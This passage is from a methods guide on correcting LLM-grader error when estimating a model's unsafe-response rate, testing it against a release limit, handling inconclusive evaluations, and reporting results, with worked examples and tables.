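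That requirement is PPI's main weakness. PPI becomes biased if the labelled set comes from another evaluation with a different share of unsafe responses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that this difference does not bias the Rogan–Gladen correction, as long as t and f stay the same.

But t and f may differ between tested models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. These are the estimates of its lead from two graders:

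| Method | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |
| PPI, separate labels for each model | +14.9 points | +13.7 points |

The uncorrected verdicts ranked the models wrongly, and the shared correction made the error much larger, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. The equivalent of t − f was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. PPI ranked the models correctly but exaggerated the lead. On mathematics questions, the graders' error rates looked similar enough to share, yet the shared correction still produced a confident difference between two almost equally accurate models. An evaluator comparing the safety of two models should therefore label responses from both. When the grader is this weak, Fiedler advises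 weakening the claim instead of picking the correction that gives the most favourable result.

### Testing a model against a release limit

A release decision may only require knowing whether the unsafe rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn this into a hypothesis test. The test assumes that the model exceeds the limit and certifies it only if the evidence against that assumption is strong. It has four steps:

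1. Have people label a small set, and use it to estimate t and f.
2. Convert the limit L on the true unsafe rate into a limit on the share that the grader fails, L′ = f + (t − f)L.
3. Subtract a safety margin from L′. For a 5% risk of wrongly certifying a model that is exactly at the limit, the margin is 1.645 standard errors.
4. Certify the model only if the grader fails a smaller share than this.

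The standard error combines uncertainty from the n graded responses with uncertainty from the labelled ones, of which n_u are unsafe and n_s are safe:

√[ L′(1 − L′)/n + L²t(1 − t)/n_u + (1 − L)²f(1 − f)/n_s ].

Suppose the limit in the running example is 3%, again with 1,000 labelled responses and 9,000 others. Then L′ is 7.55% and the margin is 1.25 percentage points, so the grader may fail at most 6.3% of responses. It fails 6.7%, so the model doesn't get its certificate, although its true rate of unsafe responses is 2%. If the evaluator knew t and f exactly, the margin would shrink to 0.46 points and the model would pass. It would also narrowly pass on the human labels alone, since 20 unsafe responses in 1,000 give a one-sided upper bound of 2.9%.

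Feng and colleagues prove when their test is more likely than human labels alone to certify a model that meets the limit. With t = 0.90, a true rate of 2% and a limit of 3%, the grader would have to fail fewer than about 1.2% of safe responses, but the grader in the running example fails 5%. At a limit of 25%, which the paper uses in its simulations, the same grader would easily satisfy the condition.

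The experiments covered toxic comments, hate speech and responses from Alpaca-7B, an old chatbot. Wrong certifications stayed at about the intended 5%, and with good graders the test clearly did better than using human labels alone. PPI usually did even better. Feng and colleagues accept the test's lower power because t and f help an evaluator diagnose and choose a grader. No practical method matched a version of the test that was given the exact values of t and f.

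The paper's abstract describes the 5% limit as guaranteed for finite samples, but the theorem adds an error term that shrinks only with the square root of the sample sizes. With 20 labelled unsafe responses, that term could be large. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may be imprecise when failures are rare, as they usually are in safety evaluations.

### When the whole evaluation is inconclusive

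An evaluation can also abstain. The full review of the running example gave an interval from 1.8% to 2.5%, so the model meets a limit of 3% and exceeds a limit of 1.5%, but the result is inconclusive for a limit of 2.3%.

The evaluator should write the rule for handling an inconclusive result before seeing any results. Otherwise, a team with a launch date will probably argue that the best estimate, 2.0%, is below 2.3%, or look for a way of counting abstentions that gives a more favorable result. The rule should specify how many more cases people will review and what happens if the result is still inconclusive. For serious harms, the evaluator should by default treat the limit as not met.

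In this example, the rule could call for auditing another 2,670 passes, which would take 267 hours at six minutes each. If the two audits together found 8 unsafe responses among 3,560 passes, the interval would narrow to between 1.9% and 2.2%, and the model would meet the limit. (This uses a 97.5% interval, because the evaluator has looked at the results twice and each look is a chance to be wrong.)

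Published cases of an evaluator declining to reach a conclusion seem to be rare. METR's review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report uses a scale that allows for this. METR rates the adequacy of the information and the rigour of the analysis separately from whether it agrees with the claim, so a reviewer can find the evidence inadequate without calling the claim false. A rating of "significant issue(s)" means that a problem leaves meaningful uncertainty about the claim or part of it.

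Comparisons between models also need the option of reporting no verdict. In its November 2026 guidance, Anthropic says that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means it scored better on a set of evaluations, and that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". If the interval for the difference between two models includes zero, the evaluation hasn't shown that either is safer.

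### What to publish

Current guidance asks evaluators to report more than a score. OpenAI wants reports to state which claim an evaluation was designed to test and give the evidence that the result is valid. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), asks for enough information that readers can understand, trust and responsibly use the results. For wellbeing evaluations, Anthropic advises checking graders against expert labels and reporting the agreement. Fiedler says reports should name any correction and explain which sources of uncertainty the interval covers.

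A report should identify the grader's version, prompt, rubric and thresholds, and then give these figures, overall and for each serious type of harm:

| Figure | In the running example |
|---|---|
| Passes, fails and abstentions | 8,900, 300 and 800 |
| Missing verdicts by cause | 800 from low confidence, no refusals or unreadable outputs |
| Coverage and selective risk | 92% and 2.2% |
| Unsafe rate with abstentions dropped, counted as safe and counted as unsafe | 3.3%, 3.0% and 11.0% |
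| Cases people checked, and unsafe ones found | 890 passes (2), 800 abstentions (60), 300 fails (120) |
| Corrected unsafe rate, with its interval | 2.0% (1.8% to 2.5%) |
| Share of unsafe responses that the grader passed | 10% (1% to 29%) |
| Share of safe responses that the grader failed | 1.8% |
| Reviewers' error rates on known cases | 0% assumed |
| Release limit, and the rule for an inconclusive result | 2.3%, audit another 2,670 passes |
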